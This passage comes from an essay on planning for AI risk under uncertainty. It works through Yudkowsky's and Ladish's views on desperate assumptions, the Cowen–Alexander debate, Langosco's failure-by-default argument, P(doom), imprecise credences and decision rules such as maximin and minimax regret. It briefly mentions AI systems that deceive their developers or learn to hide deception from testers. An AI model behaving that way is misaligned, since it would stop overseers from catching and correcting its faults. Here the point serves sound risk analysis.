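*Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* gives some indirect support. If survival is very unlikely, the worlds where it happens are mostly strange ones. For example, someone might have used AI to seize power, attacks on data centres might have stopped development, or civilisation might have collapsed and most knowledge been lost. These worlds differ from each other, so an action that helps in one may do damage in another. Moving power from AI companies to governments looks wise if humanity survives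 because governments turn out to be unusually sensible, but foolish if it survives because governments blunder into a nuclear war that happens to halt AI development. Someone who pictures today's world with one problem removed is considering only a small part of what survival might involve.

An exception would be a case where everything depended on the random starting values of one AI system, which had a 1% chance of turning out well. The surviving world would then be ordinary in every other way. The post's writer expects such cases to be a minority.

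The strangeness of worlds where humanity survives is also a problem for Yudkowsky, because whatever saves humanity may undo careful people's preparations along with everyone else's. If current policies lead to extinction, for example, survival probably involves an upheaval in policy, and years of policy work might not outlast it. This matters much less to the forecaster, who gives AI a one in five chance of going well, than to someone who gives it one in a hundred.

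### How assumptions pile up

Yudkowsky also says that people who make one comfortable assumption rarely stop there. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they tell themselves that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. He thinks that even if expected value could justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make only one such assumption in their life. In his experience, people who reason this way don't keep track of how many they have made.

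Suppose a planner bases her plan on independent assumptions, each with a 40% chance of being true. The chance that the world she imagines is the real one is 40% with one assumption, 6.4% with three, and about 1% with five, even though none of the assumptions is outlandish.

The forecaster could do this without noticing. Option A needs governments to be willing to cooperate, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Suppose it also needs inspectors to be able to detect cheating and companies to comply, each with a 40% chance, and that she forgot both when she wrote down a gain of 10 points. Then the chance that all three conditions hold is 3.2%, so A is worth 0.32 points instead of 2, and Option B is better at 1.8.

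These figures assume that the events are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the stallholder gives a 30% chance of sun at each of ten, noon and two o'clock. The chance of sun at all three times is far higher than 2.7%, because a sunny morning usually means a sunny afternoon. He should multiply the chance of sun at ten by the chance of sun at noon given sun at ten, and then by the chance of sun at two given sun at both earlier times.

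Yudkowsky himself has warned about this in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, where he criticises the forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky explains that someone estimating a later stage should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already been passed.

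The same correction can make some plans for AI more plausible. Suppose a plan rests on five assumptions, each with a 40% chance of being true. If they are independent, all five hold 1% of the time. If each after the first has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are true, all five hold 16% of the time, and if they are all true or false together, the figure is 40%. But one assumption can also make another less likely. If alignment turns out to be easy, governments may see less need for an agreement. Suppose easy alignment has a 40% chance, and cooperation has a 40% chance overall but only 20% if alignment is easy. Someone who assumes both is planning for an outcome with an 8% chance, half what it would be if the two were independent.

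An assumption can change even beliefs that seem unrelated to it. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* describes someone who is unsure whether animals matter as much as humans and whether machines can match human intelligence. Both questions depend partly on whether humans are special. Survival is more likely if machines can't match us, so assuming survival raises this person's credence that humans are special and lowers their credence that animals matter as much as we do, from 59% to 34% in the paper's example.

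Logic requires multiplying the probabilities of independent assumptions, but it doesn't limit us to one assumption. Two independent assumptions at 70% each have a 49% chance of both being true, which is better than one at 40%. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes the same point about conditions in general. Fewer conditions are usually better, but the probability that they all hold is what matters. Yudkowsky's limit is more useful as a warning to someone who has lost track of how many assumptions they are making.

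People's written plans offer some evidence about whether they really do lose count. The same post lists eight conditions that Google's AI safety plan of April 2025 needs, and says there are more. If the eight were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, all of them would hold 43% of the time. The post recommends plans with several parts, each of which can work even if the conditions for the others fail. With three independent conditions at 40% each, a plan that needs all of them succeeds 6.4% of the time, and a plan that needs any one of them succeeds 78.4% of the time. Correlation narrows this gap, and if the three conditions always hold or fail together, both plans succeed 40% of the time. Backup plans are therefore worth much less when their conditions tend to fail together.

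### Schemes that look better than they are

Yudkowsky compares aligning very capable AI to building rocket prototypes or securing computers, and expects it to be harder. When engineers misunderstand something basic about rockets, the mistake rarely makes the rocket perform better than planned. In a field like this, he thinks, a scheme that seems certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance of working, and one that seems to have a 40% chance will not work.

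This is an empirical claim about how far people overestimate their plans. To test it, researchers would need to compare predictions that engineers made before attempting something new with what happened. Yudkowsky's exact figures look like rhetoric, because he measures progress in log odds and a chance of exactly zero has no log odds. Someone who has already lowered her estimate because such schemes tend to fail shouldn't lower it again for the same reason.

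It matters which estimates are too high. If every figure in the forecaster's table is twice what it should be, halving them all leaves the break-even probabilities unchanged. But she probably knows more about preparing for the absence of cooperation, which resembles ordinary safety work, than about getting rival governments to sign an unprecedented agreement. Suppose she halves only the gains that A and C make under cooperation, to 5 and 3 points. B and C are then equal at a credence of 20%, where C was clearly ahead before, and A doesn't overtake C until the credence reaches 43%.

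### Harm when the assumption is false

Yudkowsky thinks desperate schemes usually do active harm. In his view, the people who propose them often come up with unworkable ideas and answer every criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, so nobody fixes the faults. A commenter on Ladish's post thinks questionable or complicated plans are as likely to do harm as good. Checking either claim would require a fair sample of desperate schemes, including forgotten ones, and a way to tell what would have happened without them.

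Even a small harm can change the forecaster's decision. Suppose careful companies slow down because her programme has led them to expect an agreement, the governments never sign one, and careless companies take the lead. If this harm subtracts 1 point whenever governments refuse to cooperate, A is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1.

| A is better than | If A does no harm | If A costs 1 point when governments refuse |
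|---|---|---|
| B | above 18% | above 25% |
| C | above 27% | above 38% |

At her credence of 20%, A used to add 2 points, compared with 1.8 for B, but now it adds only 1.2. Someone with a credence of 30% would have chosen A before and should now choose C. At credences below about 9%, A is worse than doing nothing.

C spends half its effort on cooperation, so it might do half the harm. It would then add 1 point instead of 1.5 when governments refuse, and A would overtake it once the favourable scenario is 33% likely. At 20%, C would still be the best choice, with 2 points. A person who looks only at the favourable scenario misses this, because A adds 10 points there in every version of the table.

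Yudkowsky's remaining complaint is that desperate schemes take resources from sounder work. The forecaster's comparison of A with B covers her own time, but not the people and money her programme might draw from others. Suppose A attracts half of B's staff, and B's gains fall in proportion. At a credence of 20%, B loses 0.9 points, which reduces A's net gain from 2 points to 1.1. That A draws resources from B is also an empirical claim, but it is easier to check than the others because someone could ask A's staff and funders what they would have done otherwise. A diplomat who joins A may never have considered B, in which case B loses nothing.

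### Ladish's reply

Ladish accepts much of this. He tells people not to rely on comfortable improbabilities and admits that his advice might encourage some of them to do so. But he distinguishes such assumptions from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". If every successful plan needs a certain condition, a person can reasonably act as if it holds, even if it probably doesn't.

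The clearest example is the assumption that it isn't already too late. A planner who assumes this gives up no chance of success, because no plan can succeed if it is too late, though she might give up a chance to make a bad outcome less bad. An unlikely assumption made for comfort is different because it ignores scenarios in which she could still have succeeded.

By this standard, governments' willingness to cooperate isn't a necessary condition. Of the 20 points in the forecaster's overall estimate, 12 come from futures where governments are willing and 8 from futures where they aren't. If she assumes cooperation, she ignores the futures that make up two-fifths of her estimate.

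Ladish's distinction seems right, but people will often find it hard to apply. A researcher might believe that every good future needs a reliable way to check whether an AI system is deceiving its developers, and overlook the possibility that humanity could decide not to build systems capable of such deception. People who have spent years on one approach may sincerely fail to see the others, and so mistake their favourite assumption for a necessary one.

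### Unknown outs and cross purposes

Several commenters think Ladish's card game is misleading on this point. Joe Collman warns that an apparent out may not be real, and that people working on AI can't tell how many other outs they have missed. Gaining more time looks like an out, for example, but it is easy to think of terrible ways to gain it, and some of them would look rational to a person who assumed there was no other hope. Collman adds that a person can make this assumption unintentionally, just by failing to ask whether anyone else might have a better idea.

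Another commenter points out that one of the outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than the player expects. If so, she should usually make ordinary good moves, because a desperate gamble could lose a game she would have survived. The forecaster may also be too pessimistic, and her plan should still make sense if she is. A third commenter compares the best available plans to tidying a computer program when nobody knows where the bugs are.

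Ladish agrees that outs are hard to find and says he doesn't currently know of any. He works on things an out would probably need and hopes somebody finds one. This is close to what Yudkowsky recommends, and Ladish thinks they favour the same strategy but differ over the attitude that helps people carry it out.

The framing can also make people forget to ask how good an out is. A player who cares only about winning should accept any sacrifice for a slightly better chance of it. One commenter notes that an action might be worth a great deal of pain if it improves the odds of surviving AI by 2 percentage points, but might not be if it improves them by 0.02 points. Someone who asks only which option gives the best chance of winning would take the action in both cases.

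Another problem arises when many people follow the advice. One commenter imagines 100 people with no shared leadership, each pursuing their own possible route to a good outcome and often working against one another. One of them might help a careful company stay ahead so that it can slow down later without losing its lead, while another campaigns to take control away from all the companies.

Suppose there are ten equally likely scenarios and ten groups, each of which assumes a different one will happen. In its own scenario, a group's work raises the chance that AI goes well by 5 percentage points. In each of the other nine, it gets in the way and lowers that chance by 1 point. Whichever scenario comes about, one group adds 5 points and the other nine subtract 9, so the chance falls by 4 points. Yet every group can truthfully say that its plan would help a lot if its assumption were true. The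 groups would do better to agree on work that helps a little in every scenario, or at least to find out which of their projects obstruct each other.

Collman also worries that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than of one that solves the problem. He expects the advice to improve what most readers do, but the harm done by a few who conclude that only something drastic can work might outweigh that benefit. Ladish considers the concern legitimate, but replies that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The example is only slightly reassuring, since the attack still killed more than a dozen people.

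### Four questions to ask about an assumption

A planner can't avoid assumptions altogether, but she can ask four questions about each one:

- Does every route to success need it?
- How many others has she already made, and how likely are they all to be true together?
- What does her plan achieve if it is false?
- Who bears the cost if it is false?

Suppose the head of an AI company thinks AI will probably end in disaster, and decides that the only hope is for his own company to build the most powerful systems first. AI might also go well because a rival turns out to be careful, or because governments slow everyone down. He is also assuming at least that his company can win the race, that it will be more careful than the others, and that it will give up some of its lead to make its systems safe. If each of these three assumptions has a 40% chance of being true, and they are independent, the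 chance that all three are true is 6.4%. They may well not be independent, because a company that takes time to be careful is less likely to win.

If he is wrong, his company has sped up the race and left everyone less time to prepare. He could reduce that harm by deciding in advance when to stop, or by sharing his safety research with his rivals. Either step would give his plan some value even if he lost.

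His case differs from the forecaster's on the last question. If she spends five years on an agreement that no government signs, and does no harm along the way, the loss is mostly her own, because she could have done other work in that time. If his assumptions are wrong, the harm falls mainly on people who had no say in his decision. He therefore needs much better evidence for his assumptions than she needs for hers, and he shouldn't be the only person who judges whether he has it.

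## What to do with a probability nobody knows

The calculations so far rest on the forecaster's 20% credence that governments will be willing to cooperate on slowing AI development. She can give some reasons for this number, but she can't show that it should be 20% rather than 10% or 40%. Nobody knows what will happen with AI, but it doesn't follow that things will probably be fine or that the chance must be about even, although people often draw one of these conclusions.

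### Why ignorance doesn't make AI safe

The economist Tyler Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He thinks nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, just as nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would lead to. He infers that every specific future is unlikely and that extinction is a distant possibility like all the others. In his view, people who argue about such futures for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything gets destroyed than how everything holds together. He concludes that society should "take the plunge".

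Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He considers three readings of Cowen's argument and tests them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

Cowen might mean that new inventions have a very good safety record. Alexander agrees that there have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he also counts about a dozen times when a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. This account of human evolution is crude, but anyone who bases their estimate on inventions still has to explain why AI is more like a printing press than like a more intelligent species,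 which is most of what people disagreed about to begin with.

Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one possibility among many. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries or long dead. But listing 99 harmless explanations beside one deadly one wouldn't make the risk 1%, because the explanations needn't be equally likely. Otherwise, thinking of another hundred harmless explanations would cut the risk to 0.5%.

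Or he might be assuming that anything unproven is false. Alexander compares this to doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

Cowen replied, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* mentions that part of the dispute was about whether Alexander had misunderstood him. Cowen also has an argument that doesn't depend on the fallacy. He thinks the stability of recent decades will end whatever happens with AI, so people can't keep things as they are and may as well get the benefits of AI. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

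Comparing the available actions is the right approach, but it requires forecasts, and Cowen makes several. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he doesn't think international cooperation is a realistic option. If nobody can foresee the future of AI, it is hard to see how he can rule out cooperation when the forecaster is unsure about it.

Cowen's distrust of long abstract arguments, which he repeats in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), is easier to defend, since every extra step is another chance to be wrong. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he still wanted a more convincing case from people who worry about AI. That is reasonable, but people who are confident that AI is safe should make a convincing case too.

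### Why ignorance doesn't make the odds even

In his reply to Cowen, Alexander also says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up. This is a case of the principle of indifference, an old rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them.

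The trouble is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose the forecaster tries to use the rule for governments:

| How she divides the possibilities | Chance of cooperation | Best option in the running table |
|---|---|---|
| They cooperate or they don't | 1/2 | A |
| They cooperate, ignore each other or race | 1/3 | A |
| They cooperate, ignore each other, race or go to war | 1/4 | C |
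| They cooperate or do one of 11 other things | 1/12 | B |

She could use the rule to justify any of her three options, even though she knows no more about governments in one row than in another. Alexander objects to this when other people count the ways a starship visit might go, but his objection applies equally to counting only two possibilities. His question about bloxors avoids the problem only because nobody knows what a bloxor is, so nobody can divide the possibilities further.

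The problem also arises where there are no separate possibilities to count. Suppose all the forecaster knows about a safety project is that it will take between one and two years. If she treats every duration in that range as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the project takes more than 18 months. But she could equally describe the same range as a speed of between half a project and one project a year. A project that takes 18 months goes at two-thirds of a project a year, which is a third of the way up the range of speeds. If she treats every speed as equally likely, the chance that the project takes more than 18 months is 33%.

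The principle works well for dice because people know that the six faces are alike. The forecaster has no comparable reason to treat cooperation and its absence as equally likely, and she knows some relevant facts, such as how earlier arms treaties came about.

### Whether AI succeeds or fails by default

Langosco argues in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* that optimists and pessimists about AI often agree about how hard the future is to predict, but disagree about what happens when people get things wrong. In some fields success is the default. Planes rarely crash, and when one does, several things have usually gone wrong together, such as bad weather, a garbled message and a pilot who didn't follow the checklist. Software is different because failure is the default. A new program usually crashes the first time it runs, and after the programmer fixes the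 bug, a second one crashes it again.

Suppose a flight ends in disaster only if three independent safeguards all fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing. The risk of disaster is one in a million. Now suppose a program works only if all 20 of its independent parts are right, and each has a 90% chance of being right. The program has about a 12% chance of working.

Langosco thinks failure is the default when people try something for the first time or face a competent adversary, and that building an AI more capable than humans would involve both. When failure is the default, not understanding the system is no reason to worry less. For example, if a company's head of security thinks its network is almost certainly insecure, a colleague can't reassure her by pointing out that she doesn't fully understand it.

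The effect of uncertainty also depends on what someone is uncertain about. Langosco doesn't know what the first AI to surpass humans at scientific research will be like, and considers this bad news because a safety plan that relies on a particular kind of AI will probably fail. But not knowing whether governments will restrict AI development is better news than being sure they won't. Langosco describes someone whose detailed picture of the future implies a 99% chance of disaster, but who lowers this to 90% to allow for helpful surprises. They lower it because specific things could help, such as regulation or faster progress in safety research, not because uncertainty in general should make people less gloomy.

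Several commenters reply that calling failure the default requires a theory of what AI will be like, and that the two sides disagree about this theory. One compares the debate to worrying about a huge bomb made from a chemical that nobody has produced. Everyone agrees that the bomb would be dangerous, but it is unclear whether anyone can make or store the chemical, or whether it would react at all. Langosco accepts that the post shouldn't convince a sceptic by itself.

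A field can change from one kind to the other. Early aircraft crashed often, and aviation became safe because engineers could study the wreckage and try again. Much therefore depends on how many failures AI developers can survive. Suppose each attempt to align a very capable AI has an independent 20% chance of working. The chance of success is 20% if the first failure is fatal, but 89% if developers get ten attempts.

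If developers stop one AI system from deceiving its users and the same method works on the next, more capable one, they are learning from their failures, and success may be becoming the default. If each new generation needs a new fix, or learns to hide the deception from its testers, failure looks more like the default. Tests on weak systems can't settle the question, though, because a weak system may not be able to do what people fear from a strong one.

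### Whether a number means anything here

An insurer can estimate the chance of a flood by counting how often similar houses have flooded. An engineer can use a well-tested theory to calculate how likely a bridge is to collapse. When neither is possible, people can turn to someone whose earlier forecasts on similar questions were accurate. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, because those estimates have none of these foundations.

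Superforecasters do have good records, but on other questions. A good record is also weak evidence of how well someone judges very unlikely events. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Suppose a forecaster says 0.1% when the true chance is 2%, an error of a factor of 20. On average, this worsens her score slightly less than saying 50% when the true chance is 52%, so she could make that mistake for years and still have an excellent score.

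*Red-teaming existential risk from AI* argues more broadly that expertise may not improve any forecast that looks more than a decade ahead and needs several assumptions to hold. Its example is a doctor, who is much better than an eight-year-old at reading a scan but may be no better at judging whether an apocalypse is coming. The claim seems too strong, since an AI researcher at least knows which safety methods people have tried and how they failed. But the same researcher can know very little about how governments behave.

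Researchers who model AI risk also describe how little they have to base their estimates on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The usual method is to break a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each and combine them, as nuclear engineers did in a 1975 study of reactor safety. Those engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for an AI system that people use for almost anything. Most modellers also assume that the steps are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at avoiding detection too.

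No one can properly check the results either. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues mainly consider terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, along with some ways of losing control of it. A single probability that AI goes well has to cover much more, so it is even harder to support.

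Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain why there is no good theory to calculate from. Developers train AI systems on data instead of designing each part, so they have no blueprint for predicting what a system will do. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people trust precise figures too much, but they still favour using numbers, partly because numbers let people compare dangers and state how unsure they are.

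Another reason to use a number is that the forecaster can't avoid acting as if she had one. If she accepts the running table and chooses option B, which prepares for a lack of cooperation, her choice makes sense only if she puts the chance of cooperation below 9%. Refusing to name a figure doesn't change this, and it makes her choice harder to criticise. Alexander similarly criticises Cowen's phrase "distant possibility", which could mean 33%, 5% or 1%. If Cowen gave a number, people could ask him why it wasn't higher.

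But this argument supports only a rough number. If the forecaster chooses option C, which does some of both, she acts as if the chance is between 9% and 27%, and her choice doesn't require a more exact estimate.

Jackson and colleagues point out that two rough models might give very different figures for the damage AI will do each year but rank the ways of reducing it in the same order. Getting the same ranking from both is useful for deciding what to do, though less so if both models contain the same mistake, such as treating connected steps as independent.

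Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger against a government than against the forecaster. A government that restricts a company because of a 20% risk has to justify itself to people who think the risk is 1%, and it has no evidence that would settle the matter. The forecaster is deciding how to spend her own time, and she has to spend it on something.

### The argument over "P(doom)"

People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI disaster. In 2026 some of them argued online about whether to stop asking. Critics, including people who are very worried about AI, think the question is too vague. Someone who expects AI to kill almost everyone but keep a few thousand people alive might answer 0%, because she takes doom to mean extinction. People may also have different periods in mind, such as the next ten years or the whole century.

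The critics also worry that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose one researcher privately thinks the risk is 10% and another thinks it is 50%, so the average is 30%. If the second researcher hears the first one's figure and moves halfway towards it before answering, he says 30% and the average falls to 20%. The first researcher's opinion now has three times the weight of the second's in that average.

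Their other complaint is that a single number treats the future as something that just happens to people. Someone might say 5% because she thinks alignment is easy, or because she is sure everyone will see the danger and slow down. In the second case, her low number depends on it not reassuring other people. Similarly, if the head of a company says publicly that his rivals will never slow down, they may conclude that he won't either.

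Defenders of the question reply that "I'm worried about AI" is at least as vague. They find that a rough number quickly shows whether someone thinks the risk is around 0.1% or between 10% and 90%, which often explains the policies that person supports. Asking for a number can also reveal how worried someone is, since a cheerful researcher who calls the risk "high" may mean that he expects his children to die. As for fatalism, most people can change the chance of disaster only very slightly, so their own choices barely affect the number they should give.

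That last reply works for one person but less well for large groups or governments, whose choices could change the odds a lot. P(doom) seems much more useful for starting a conversation than for making a decision. The forecaster's table doesn't include it. She needs to estimate the chance that governments will be willing to cooperate, and how much each programme would achieve whether or not they are. Those questions are narrower, and people can look for evidence about them.

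### Using a range

The forecaster might decide that 20% is too precise and that she can say only "somewhere between 5% and 40%". Philosophers call this an imprecise credence, a range or set of probabilities held in place of a single number. She can picture it as a committee in her head, where each member has an exact probability. One member says 5%, another says 40%, and others fall in between. She holds a firm opinion only where they all agree.

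Suppose someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if governments cooperate. With a credence of exactly 20%, she should buy it for anything less than 20p and sell it for anything more. With a range of 5% to 40%, the whole committee would buy below 5p and sell above 40p, but would disagree at any price in between. A range seems to fit the way many people feel about AI. It also lets her distinguish a fair coin, which she is sure has a 50% chance of landing heads, from a question she knows nothing about.

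A range is also hard to justify. If she can't defend 20%, it is unclear how she can defend both 5% and 40%. She could use the lowest and highest estimates of people she respects, but then the range depends on whom she respects. If she included every serious estimate of the risk of catastrophe, that range would run from well below 1% to more than half. She could instead vary the assumptions behind her own estimate and see how far it moves. She would at least learn which assumptions to examine.

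To learn from evidence, she has to rule out some extreme views at the start, even if a range from 0% to 100% seems safer. Evidence can move someone from 5% to 17%, but no ordinary evidence moves someone who is already at 0% or 100%, so the ends of that range would stay where they were.

Evidence can also widen a range. Suppose governments announce talks, and she thinks this is four times as likely if they are willing to cooperate as if they aren't. The low end of her range rises from 5% to 17% and the high end from 40% to 73%, so the range widens from 35 points to 56. This is less worrying than it looks, because the distance between the ends in log odds hasn't changed.

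Another case is stranger and harder to explain away. Suppose a bill is before parliament and the forecaster's credence that it will pass runs from 10% to 90%. An official who knows whether it will pass tosses a fair coin where she can't see it. Heads matches the bill passing and tails matches it failing, and he tells her only whether the coin matched.

Before he speaks, her credence in heads is exactly 50%. If he says there was a match, the coin landed heads if and only if the bill will pass, so her credence in heads must equal her credence that the bill will pass, which ranges from 10% to 90%. If he says there was no match, the coin landed heads if and only if the bill will fail, and her credence in heads again ranges from 10% to 90%. She knows in advance that, whatever he says, she will go from a precise opinion about the coin to almost no opinion. Philosophers call this dilation.

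Some of them think it shows that imprecise credences are irrational, since free information shouldn't be guaranteed to make a person less sure. Others think the wide range is correct, because the official has linked the coin to something she knows very little about. A person with a single credence of 50% in the bill would stay at 50% for heads and avoid the problem. But she would have to defend that 50%, and she couldn't use the principle of indifference to do so.

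### Testing whether the number matters

Before settling any of this, the forecaster can compare a range with the break-even probabilities from the running table, which were about 9% between B and C and about 27% between C and A.

| Her range for cooperation | Best option |
|---|---|
| 3% to 8% | B throughout |
| 10% to 25% | C throughout |
| 30% to 60% | A throughout |
| 5% to 40% | B, C or A, depending on the true chance |

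If her range for the chance of cooperation is 30% to 60%, she is very unsure, but A is the best choice throughout the range, so she can stop arguing about the number. If her range is 5% to 40%, it includes both break-even points, and each option is best in some part of it. A better estimate is worth getting only in the second case.

She can also estimate how much to spend on research. Suppose, for this estimate only, that she treats 5%, 20% and 40% as equally likely to be the right figure. Without further research, C is the best choice and adds an average of 2.48 percentage points to the chance that AI goes well. If she could find out the right figure first, she would choose B at 5%, C at 20% and A at 40%, and the average would rise to 2.78 points. Perfect information would therefore be worth about 0.3 points, and she should spend at most about 11% of her programme's resources on getting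 it. Real research would be worth less, because a few months of interviews with diplomats might only narrow the range from 5–40% to 10–35%, and either C or A could still be the best choice.

The equal weights are invented, and someone with an imprecise credence wouldn't accept them. She can repeat the calculation with other weights and see whether research still looks worthwhile. A range that only just crosses a break-even point rarely justifies much research anyway. If her range is 20% to 30%, choosing C can lose her at most 0.15 points.

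The break-even points also depend on her guesses about what each programme would achieve. With a range of 30% to 60%, A is the best choice across the whole range only if it would add more than 9.5 points under cooperation, and C is at least as good across the whole range if A would add 7 or less. If she thinks A could add anywhere from 6 to 12 points, she would do better to study what an agreement could achieve than to keep refining her estimate of how likely governments are to sign one.

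## Decision rules that do not need a single probability

If the forecaster can say only that the chance of cooperation is somewhere between 5% and 40%, she can't work out a single expected value for each option. Each of her three options is best in some part of that range, and further research may not narrow the range enough to settle the choice. She could instead use a rule that doesn't need a single probability. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several, and they don't all give her the same answer.

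### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and keeps "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A casino faces risk because it knows the odds of every bet at its roulette tables. Nobody can work out the odds that governments will cooperate, so the forecaster faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

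Some people think this distinction makes no difference to how people should decide. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage proved that people whose choices follow certain consistency rules act as if they had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility (expected value, with results measured by how much the person wants them). On this view, we could infer the forecaster's probability for cooperation from her choices, even if she can't state one.

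Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, challenged this with a game. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the player doesn't know the mix in the other. She chooses an urn to draw from and wins $100 if the ball is red. Most people choose the 50-50 urn, and they choose it again when the prize is for drawing a black ball instead.

No single probability fits both choices. If the player prefers the 50-50 urn when red wins, she must think the chance of red in the unknown urn is below 50%. If she also prefers it when black wins, she must think the same about black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

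*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues that many reasonable people choose like this deliberately and do not want to follow Savage's rules. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes this dislike of unknown odds, called ambiguity aversion, as ubiquitous in the real world.

Preferring the 50-50 urn is common, but it may still be a mistake. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that a player who may pick her own colour can toss a coin to decide between red and black, then draw from the unknown urn. If that urn holds 30 red balls and 70 black ones, her chance of winning is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%, and any other mix also gives 50%. So she has no reason to pay extra for the 50-50 urn.

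The forecaster could likewise toss a coin to choose between working for cooperation (A) and preparing for its absence (B). On average, this would add 5.5 percentage points to the chance that AI goes well if governments cooperate, and 1 point if they don't. Option C, which does some of both, adds 6 and 1.5 points, so it is a better hedge than the coin toss in either case.

### Rules that ignore probabilities

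The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst-case result. In the running table, the worst result is 0 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C, so a forecaster who follows maximin would choose C.

Maximin makes sense in a game like chess, where an opponent is looking for the move that hurts you most. Governments aren't trying to make the forecaster's plan fail, and outside such games maximin gives far too much weight to remote possibilities. Suppose there is a one in a million chance of a political scandal in which A and C would achieve nothing and B would still add half a point. The worst results are now 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so under maximin she should switch to B. Maximin ignores probabilities, so the same would be true if the chance were one in a trillion.

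The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed looking at the best result as well. The forecaster chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for each option's best result and gives the rest to its worst:

- A: 10*w* + 0(1 − *w*) = 10*w*
- B: 2*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + *w*
- C: 6*w* + 1.5(1 − *w*) = 1.5 + 4.5*w*

She should choose A if her weight on the best result is above about 27%, and C if it is lower. She should never choose B, because C's best and worst results are both better than B's.

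That 27% is also the break-even probability between C and A, because cooperation is the best case for both options and the weight enters the calculation as a probability of cooperation would. Someone who uses Hurwicz's rule to avoid defending a probability has to defend a weight instead. That may be harder, since evidence about governments can change a probability but not a weight that only describes how hopeful she wants to be.

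Savage proposed a rule called minimax regret. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between what it achieves and what the best available option would have achieved there. The decision maker finds each option's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the option for which it is smallest.

| Option | Regret if governments cooperate | Regret if they refuse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
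| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

She should choose A by this rule. If she chooses A and governments refuse, she misses the 2 points that B would have added, but if she chooses B and they cooperate, she misses 9. People often defend working for an unlikely good outcome with roughly this argument, that they have little to lose and a lot to gain.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that A would add 10 points under cooperation. If A would add fewer than 8, C's largest regret would be smaller than A's. The rule also ignores how likely cooperation is. If the chance is 1%, A adds an expected 0.1 points and B an expected 1.99, but under the rule she should still choose A.

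Another objection is that her choice can depend on options she doesn't want. Suppose a funder offers to pay for option E, which adds 5 points if governments refuse and nothing if they cooperate. The largest regrets become 5 for A, 9 for B, 4 for C and 10 for E, so she should switch from A to C. If the funder then withdraws the offer, she should switch back to A, although she was never going to choose E and nothing about A or C has changed.

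### Rules that use a range

None of these rules explains the choices people make with Ellsberg's urns. Every bet pays $100 at best and nothing at worst, so maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all rank the urns equally. Ellsberg pointed out that none of the familiar rules of the time fitted the choices.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule called maxmin expected utility, which uses a range of probabilities. A person finds each option's lowest expected value across her range, then chooses the option for which that value is highest. Suppose a winning bet pays $100 and a player thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 30% and 70%. A bet on either colour from that urn then has a lowest expected value of $30. The same bet on the 50-50 urn has an expected value of $50, so she chooses that urn whichever colour she is betting on.

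With a range of 5% to 40%, the forecaster gets:

- A: lowest at 5%, where it is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5
- B: lowest at 40%, where it is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6
- C: lowest at 5%, where it is 1.5 + 4.5 × 0.05 = 1.725

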